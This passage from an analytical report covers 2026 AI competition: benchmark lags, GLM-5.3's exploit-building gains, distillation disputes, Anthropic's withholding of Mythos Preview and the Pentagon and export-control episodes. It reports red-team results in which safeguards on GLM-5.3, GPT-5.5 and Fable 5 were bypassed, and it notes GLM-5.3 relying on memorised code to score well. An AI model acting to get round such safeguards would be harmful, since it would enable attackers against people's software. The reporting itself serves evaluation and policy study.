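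The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every generation of models with the same tests, because "every benchmark is a product of a particular era." Every model scores near the top on an old test, so the lag seems to disappear, while followers may score close to zero on a new one. For example, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's description of its own model, reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 per cent and the best American model 89 per cent on version 2.1 of Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work. On the harder version 3.0, they scored 5 and 35 per cent.

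Gaps are also larger on private tests, perhaps because developers cannot tune their models to those tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 within about four points of the best American model on public mathematics and science questions, except on one set where it trailed by more than eight. On an unpublished test of translating programs into other languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 80. Buyers with routine work may therefore find a substitute months before buyers with long, unfamiliar tasks do.

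### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. Both use the same 753-billion-parameter base model, and *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain to post-training.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company trained the model in a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces and rewarded it for finishing long tasks. Its staff could not build enough workspaces, so AI agents built many of them. Other agents graded the results, and the company used a grader's verdicts only if that grader accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

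| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Best American model compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym: finding known vulnerabilities | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench: building working attacks | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym: attacks built in six hours, out of 869 | 39 | 130 | 293 |
| Artificial Analysis index | 53 | 60 | 63 |

Z.ai ran or compiled the first three comparisons. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 beat every other model tested, but all the current models scored between 77 and 85 per cent, so the test hardly separates them. On both tests of building attacks, it more than doubled GLM-5.2's score but remained far behind the leaders. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

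GLM-5.3's high score for finding vulnerabilities may come partly from memory. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and examined how the model found them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code it remembered from training. Irregular saw closed models do this too, so it probably inflates every model's score and need not affect the ranking. GLM-5.3 also completed three of Irregular's 13 longer attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. The first closed model to show such ability came out eight months earlier, in December 2025.

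The model does well outside security too. FrontierSWE, an independent test of difficult software projects, ranked it second behind Claude Fable 5, KrASIA reported.

Z.ai initially held back the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company would wait two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the safeguards included screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public. It then published the weights, and by late 2026 people were downloading the model from Hugging Face about 410,000 times a month.

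Two weeks is short compared with a lag of six or seven months, and the safeguards did not add much. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past them in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has reason to stress the danger of open weights. But Irregular had a similar result, as the model refused none of its attack tasks.

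By October the capability was also cheap to use. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 build working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox, with about $1,000 of computing for each. An attacker with that budget does not need a large cloud provider or an account with an American developer.

### How much followers depend on distillation

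If followers mostly copy the leaders' answers, a leader could lengthen the lag by guarding its service better or by not selling the model at all. American officials and companies have repeatedly accused Chinese developers of such copying. Anthropic has complained about MiniMax, and the White House said in an April 2026 memorandum about "unauthorized distillation campaigns" that the copies did not match the full performance of the originals. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was, citing GLM-5.1's hacking skills as a counterexample.

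In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to advanced Nvidia chips covered by American export controls. If he is right about the chips, the company had more compute than outsiders assumed, and less of Kimi K3's performance needs to be attributed to copying.

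Kimi K3's uneven results look like those of a distilled model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's screens block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of that skill. A model trained on those answers could do well on general tests and badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did. But a company that hadn't distilled Claude and had put less effort into training its model on cyberattacks would get the same pattern.

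GLM-5.3 is better evidence, and it supports the opposite conclusion. Its ExploitBench score more than doubled in two months with the same base model, after Z.ai trained it on security tasks that can be checked automatically. It reached 54.4 per cent about four months after Mythos Preview, which scored 57.2 per cent when CAISI tested it. CAISI's version of the test seems slightly stricter than Z.ai's, because it scored GLM-5.2 three points lower, so the true gap may be about six points. Z.ai had little opportunity to copy Mythos Preview's answers, because Anthropic had given the model only to selected users. Z.ai may still have distilled more general skills from public models, which would make its own training more productive.

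Distillation probably saves followers time and money, especially on general skills, but they do not seem to need it for every advance. Nobody has published a measurement of how much longer the lag would be without it. Judging by GLM-5.3, a leader that stopped all distillation might add a few months to the lag on skills that are easy to check automatically. It might gain more on skills that are hard to grade, because a follower has no simple way to reward good answers without a stronger model to learn from. Followers would still have published methods, falling costs and one another's open weights.

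### Adding the time before release

All these lags are measured from the release of a closed model, but its developer had the capability before then. Closed developers also have stronger unreleased models, as Mills reported of Anthropic and OpenAI. The real lag between leader and follower is therefore longer than the measured one. Tech Jacks Solutions attributes this inference to Epoch AI.

The correction is simple when the dates are known. Suppose a leader finishes a model three months before releasing it. Four months after that release, a follower releases an equal model that it finished two weeks earlier. The measured lag is four months, but the lag between the finishing dates is six and a half months (three months plus four months minus two weeks).

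The longer figure measures how far ahead the leader's own researchers are. It also measures how much warning the leader can give before others have the same capability, if it tells people as soon as it finishes the model. The delay for buyers is still only four months if the leader would otherwise have released the model on the usual schedule and withholding it does not slow the follower. Withholding for longer than that mostly affects buyers who cannot or will not use the follower's model.

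## What Anthropic gained by withholding Mythos Preview

In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full-size version of GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news, so it published only a small version at first, then larger ones in stages while it watched for misuse. In August, about six months after OpenAI withheld the model, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own full-size copy. They had trained it with about $50,000 of free cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

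Nobody could have copied a frontier model on that budget in 2026. But a little over two weeks after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview that April, OpenAI released a model with similar hacking skills.

### What Anthropic withheld and who got it

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and building working attacks that exploit them. In a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

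Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same capability before long, and some of them might not be careful with it. It therefore first gave the model to organisations that could repair important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The eleven outside launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

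The time gained by withholding Mythos Preview depended on how soon another company could release a model with similar hacking skills. Anthropic estimated that this would take six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*.

### How close GPT-5.5 came

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and AISI published its test of the model at the end of the month. AISI uses 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, in which a model must break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. On the hardest level, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview 68.6 per cent, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The best older model scored 52.4 per cent. GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview did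 so in three.

Neither difference is large enough to rank the models. The published percentages all fit a set of 21 tasks with five attempts at each, which would put GPT-5.5 ahead by three successes out of 105. With samples of that size, chance alone easily produces a gap of six percentage points. Earlier in April, the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview scored 73 per cent on expert tasks, which differs from its later score by more than the two models' scores differ from each other.

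The network attack gives even less information. If both models had a one in four chance of completing an attempt, their totals after ten attempts each would still differ about four times in five. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to poorly protected companies.

Later tests suggest that the partners had a better model than GPT-5.5. The AI Security Institute received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, according to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Two equally capable models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it before.

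Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that AISI's first comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview, while the Project Glasswing partners received a stronger one. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 per cent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Given their release dates, the trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in early November and GPT-5.5's in late July. The gap between the two models is therefore three to four months, though the intervals are wide enough to allow for almost none.

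Point Estimate's *How good is Mythos?* argues that Mythos Preview was not a big jump. It scored 83.1 per cent on the CyberGym benchmark and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8, both in line with the trend. Epoch AI replies that CyberGym no longer separates the best models, because some of its task descriptions are so vague that even a perfect model would fail. Higher scores are still possible on the newer benchmarks for building exploits, and Mythos Preview had a clear lead on those. Epoch AI has the better argument, at least about exploits.

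So Anthropic overestimated how long a roughly comparable model would take, but may have been about right for an equal one. Withholding Mythos Preview did not slow OpenAI at all. GPT-5.5 must have been nearly finished when Anthropic made its announcement, and OpenAI could not have trained it on Mythos Preview's answers because it had never been able to use the model. AISI thinks models now gain hacking skill as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, any developer that reaches the frontier will produce a model that can hack, even without trying to.

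### Whether attackers could use GPT-5.5

OpenAI had the capability within weeks, but restricted access to it. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Ordinary customers got GPT-5.5 with screens that block requests for working exploits. Security staff who proved their identity met fewer refusals. From 7 May, a small group of vetted defenders of critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI had trained this version mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to be much more capable. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cites a person familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber who described it as roughly on par with Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the same vetted users a stronger version in June.

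Security expert Bruce Schneier pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) that GPT-5.5 was generally available while Mythos was not. But whether people could use GPT-5.5 maliciously depended on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a jailbreak that bypassed those safeguards on every malicious request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

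The length of the delay therefore depended on the attacker. A well-staffed criminal group or a foreign intelligence service might have had a useful substitute for Mythos Preview by the end of April. Someone who could not get past the screens had to wait until the end of August, nearly five months after Anthropic's announcement, when the open-weights model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview's level.

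| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| Late April | GPT-5.5 with safeguards | Anyone |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Vetted defenders |
| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations |
| 9 June | Fable 5 with safeguards | Anyone |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Project Glasswing partners |
| Late August | GLM-5.3, open weights | Anyone, with removable safeguards |

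### From partners to the public

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, health care and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also gives a new forecast that many other AI companies will have models of this class within six to 12 months.

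Anthropic said in the same announcement that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built safeguards good enough for a general release. A week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the version for Project Glasswing partners. Separate programs check each request to Fable 5 and pass risky ones about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, an older, weaker model.

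Anthropic is unlikely to have solved the problem in seven days. On 2 June it had said the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise, and later that month it settled for strong ones. It acknowledged that Fable 5's screens would catch harmless requests, and for the time being it sent most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model. On average, the screens triggered in fewer than five per cent of sessions. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of trying, although AISI made progress towards one in a short trial.

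These results suggest that Fable 5's safeguards were harder to break than GPT-5.5's had been in April, though the tests differed. The nine weeks between the two announcements gave Anthropic time to build Fable 5's safeguards. That time may be the clearest benefit of withholding Mythos Preview, because it did not depend on rivals staying behind or on anyone outside the company acting quickly.

Fable 5 has stayed on sale since then, apart from about two weeks in June when a government order took it offline (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic still withholds the version with fewer safeguards. In September it released Fable 5.1 to everyone but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of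 three levels of access.

### What defenders did with the time

The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about six weeks, mostly in their own software, according to a May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. A Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times the usual number of patches.

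These companies employ people who can repair their code, but much of the internet also runs on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes a running count of the results. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many flaws had been reported and patched by 22 May, and The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* gives figures for the earlier stages. The November figures come from Anthropic (2026) and include flaws found by other Claude models.

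| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched six per cent of the reported flaws by May and 12 per cent by November. Between those dates they received about 149 reports a week and fixed about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

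The patch rate was slightly higher for serious flaws. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 of them, and maintainers had patched 75. Another 827 were confirmed, but Anthropic had not yet reported them. That left about 1,280 serious flaws that Anthropic knew about and nobody was known to have fixed, a month after GPT-5.5 came out and less than three weeks before Fable 5 did.

Anthropic gives several reasons for the low numbers. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it, so the true number of patches is probably higher. But several maintainers said they could not keep up, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out flaws that are still unpatched.

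Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, questions Anthropic's counts. About five months into the project, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed public ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws in one group as serious, while the maintainers agreed on only 51.3 per cent. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities and so competes with free lists such as the ledger, but anyone can check his figures against it. If the maintainers are right about severity, fewer of the unpatched flaws are dangerous than Anthropic's totals suggest.

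A patch protects only the people who install it. Anthropic found that Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already public Windows flaw, Axios reported. Attackers with such a model can therefore use a newly announced flaw long before most organisations update their machines.

### How much of this needed a withheld model

Defenders might have found many of the same flaws with models that anyone could buy. The security start-up AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, had already run other AI tools on their code before they tried Mythos Preview. It flagged five problems, one of which turned out to be a real, low-severity vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

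Companies also used a public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks through a product Anthropic had just launched. That is more than three times the number of open-source patches in the November count, mostly because the companies were fixing their own code.

Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations, mostly large technology firms, was 142 per cent above its 2025 average in April and 262 per cent above it in May. It is hard to say how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from Anthropic's spending on the search. Mythos Preview's big advance was in building exploits. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better, both of which save human time.

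A good argument for withholding Mythos Preview is that attackers would have gained most from a general release. They need exploits, while defenders could do much of their searching with public models. For the same reason, the head start helped defenders less than one would conclude from the totals. Defenders were short of people to check and repair code, and Anthropic could have paid for more of them without withholding the model. A longer delay would have given open-source projects time to make about 23 patches a week, unless someone also paid for more maintainers.

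### Whether the danger was marketing

Mythos Preview's capability was real, though the curl result shows that some of the claims about finding flaws deserved more caution. AISI, which does not sell models, found a large improvement over earlier models. Sceptics say that Anthropic exaggerated the danger to promote its product, and point out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well and its release caused no disaster. This is weak evidence of exaggeration, because GPT-5.5 came with safeguards and was probably worse at building exploits than the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic withheld.

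Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to hold the model back. The Decoder mentions critics who think the company lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Anthropic's prices and later conduct make this plausible. Mythos Preview cost partners $25 per million input tokens once their free credits ran out, compared with $10 for Fable 5. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when the company had enough capacity. If the critics are right, withholding the model removed less supply than it seemed to.

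None of this shows that the safety reasons were false. A company short of chips can also believe that its model is dangerous, and here either reason would have led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. A better test of the safety reasons would be a case in which Anthropic had plenty of idle chips and still refused to sell.

### Who was left out

By June about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. Even if only 200,000 need them, the programme had reached about one in a thousand. The launch partners included some of the world's richest technology companies, which could already afford large security teams.

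Anthropic declined to name the organisations it added in June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot judge whether it chose well. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* quotes press reports that the organisations came from countries friendly to the United States, such as Canada, Germany, India and Japan. Hospitals in other countries may run the same software as hospitals in these ones.

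Choosing large software suppliers as partners protected many people who never had access to the model. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who updates the browser benefits. Every company that uses an open-source library also benefits when the maintainers fix it. Outsiders who relied on software written in-house gained much less, since no partner was looking at their code. They could apply to OpenAI's programme from the spring, so Anthropic's choice of partners mattered less than it would have if Anthropic had been the only supplier of such a model.

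Wider access would also have carried risk. Investigators were looking into a report that someone had reached Mythos Preview without permission through an outside vendor, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos*. In April the White House had urged Anthropic not to admit more users, on national security grounds. Anthropic quadrupled the number of organisations with access anyway, after several weeks of work with the government, and required each new one to meet its security standards first. That requirement favours well-funded applicants over some of the organisations that most need help finding flaws, such as a small water company with one part-time technician.

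## What buyers do when a model is refused or switched off

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from buyers who had never had it, but two other events in 2026 took Claude models away from people already using them. In February the US government ordered its agencies to drop Claude after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for two purposes. In June an export-control order took Anthropic's newest models offline for everyone. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, while most users of the models shut down in June seem to have found a substitute within days, often an older Claude model.

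### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

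Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably and that the law did not anticipate what AI could do with data on Americans. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon objected partly for practical reasons. An official told Axios that the two categories had a large grey area and that negotiating individual cases with a supplier was unworkable (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)).

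Once Anthropic had handed over a model for use on military systems, it had no technical means of enforcing its terms, because it could not see the Pentagon's requests, change the model or shut it down. Lundbeck had been in a slightly better position with pentobarbital, because a hospital that broke its promise would soon need another delivery, which Lundbeck could refuse. The closest Anthropic could come to that was withholding the next version of Claude.

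### How the government punished the refusal

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that the Pentagon had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

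Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Within days, agencies including the Treasury, the State Department and the Department of Veterans Affairs began cutting off Claude.

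Hegseth's ban also affected private firms that had no dispute with Anthropic. One investor said ten of his defence start-ups had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Microsoft interpreted the ban more narrowly and kept offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon, The Jerusalem Post reported.

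The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, roughly one per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in late 2025. Lundbeck had given up a similarly small part of its sales. But Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A company deciding whether to refuse this buyer therefore has to consider possible losses much larger than the contract itself. Still, investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round by June, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

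Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had applied the label under two laws. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. It also found that the company did not fit the older law's definition of a supply chain risk, which covers an adversary who might sabotage a system. The court accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, so the ruling did not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude.

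On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under a 2018 law with a broader definition (Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). The vote was two to one. The majority read the law to mean that anyone who can manipulate a product to deny its function may be a risk, however good the motive (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)).

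The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, pointed out that whoever replaces Anthropic must now agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". If the decision stands, each remaining supplier has a stronger reason to keep selling, so a refusal is less likely to spread.

The government's conduct suggests that it has more difficulty punishing a seller when it has no alternative supplier. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump had promised never to do business with Anthropic again, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports from about that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5.5, so no other company offered a model with comparable hacking skills. The government did carry out its threats for ordinary work, where it had several suppliers.

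### Why replacement took seven months

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks, according to Scientific American. The Pentagon therefore had a willing seller with a comparable product almost at once, but it still took until the autumn to finish switching.

The war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and the military reportedly used Claude in it (Ticong, *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, 2026). In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month even to start moving those operations to other models (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

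Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved by 10 September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon's own 180-day deadline had passed about a week earlier. On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, in an article that Prensa Libre reprinted as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

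Much of the delay probably came from the software built around the model. Maven, the Palantir system that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting, relied on many prompts and workflows written for Claude. Someone had to adapt and test these prompts and workflows for each replacement, and new models also needed security approval for classified networks. A developer starting a new project has none of this work. So the catch-up lag alone is a poor estimate of how long a refusal affects an established customer, since here the lag was close to zero but the switch took seven months.

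But the Pentagon kept using Claude throughout the change, partly because Anthropic had offered to help with an orderly handover and partly because Anthropic had no way to switch off the copies already in place. These copies served much the same purpose as the states' stocks of pentobarbital. A copy doesn't expire as the drug did, but rivals' newer models soon make it a poor choice.

It is harder to say whether the replacements are as good. Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found SpaceXAI's Grok far faster. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and Sankar's company sells Maven, so neither was likely to say the new models were worse. One official told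 Vincent that Claude on a home computer did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but mostly blamed the limits of the Pentagon's chatbot portal, which would have slowed Claude too.

Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic. Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the portal at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*), and Maven's users now have at least two models. Smaller firms have also benefited, with generals starting to call defence AI start-ups within weeks of the ban (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). The next supplier to refuse the Pentagon will probably cause it much less trouble than Anthropic did.

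### Whether rivals supplied the refused uses

Anthropic had been willing to do nearly all the work that the Pentagon moved to other suppliers. Claude's terms of use allowed intelligence analysis on Maven, so moving that work to ChatGPT isn't evidence that anyone supplied what Anthropic had refused. Whether another supplier permits the two refused uses is a separate question from whether the military has gone ahead with them.

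Other suppliers probably permit at least one. In January Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" clause, and he later told Amodei that the other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If officials followed the order, the contracts with Google and SpaceXAI contain the clause.

OpenAI's position is less clear. According to Scientific American, it first accepted the Pentagon's demand for full flexibility, then quickly added limits on surveillance after an outcry from staff and the public. If those limits are binding, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it had refused from Anthropic, and it still lacks permission to use ChatGPT for mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei, whose customer OpenAI had just taken, dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. "Lawful" surveillance may still cover a great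 deal, since the Pentagon can already legally collect large amounts of information on people, including their social media posts, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

The reports of the changeover do not establish that the military has used any model for either purpose, and a military would have good reasons to keep such use secret. The leakage rate for the refused uses is therefore unknown. It is presumably high for autonomous weapons, because at least two rivals probably allow that use and can serve it with spare copies of models they have already built.

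Anthropic also had little existing use to stop, because its terms had never allowed either purpose. Microsoft was in the same position in 2020, when it refused to sell face recognition to police departments that were not its customers. A refusal like this can keep the seller's own product out of a practice before it starts. Showing that Anthropic's refusal did more would require finding a programme that the Pentagon delayed or dropped for lack of a supplier.

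### The June shutdown

Late on Friday 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred the company from giving any foreign national access to them. The order covered even foreigners living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic said it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, Kahn reported. Hospira had faced a similar problem with thiopental.

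Officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that it would get similar help from models still on sale, including GPT-5.5. The government fully lifted the controls on 1 July, and access returned on 3 July.

This shutdown is a useful test of how buyers react, because one of the best models in the world became unavailable overnight, for reasons unrelated to demand, and came back three weeks later. It is no evidence about Anthropic's restraint, because the company did not choose it.

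*Quantitative Analysis*, a blog post on the shutdown, tries to trace where the users went. It compares each company's share of the tokens in users' prompts on OpenRouter, a service through which developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7 per cent in the week of the release to 17.6 per cent two weeks later, while Z.ai's rose from zero to 6.7 per cent after it launched GLM-5.2. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

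The post's numbers do not support this conclusion. The table below multiplies each share by total traffic, except for Z.ai, where it adds up the post's daily counts because the post's weekly shares for Z.ai appear to include GLM-5.2 but leave out the older GLM-5.1. Z.ai started at about 60 billion tokens a day, not zero.

| Prompt tokens on OpenRouter, trillions | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
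| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 4.6 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Z.ai | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| OpenAI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek | 6.9 | 7.1 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
| Google | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| All companies | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |

Anthropic's traffic fell by only about five per cent between the week Fable 5 was released and the last week of June, and was still more than a fifth higher than in the week before the release. Since Fable 5 was gone, this traffic must have gone to Anthropic's other models. The simplest explanation is that most users went back to Claude Opus 4.8 or had never left it. Switching was easy because they could keep the same account and supplier, and nobody had built much around a model that had been on sale for three days.

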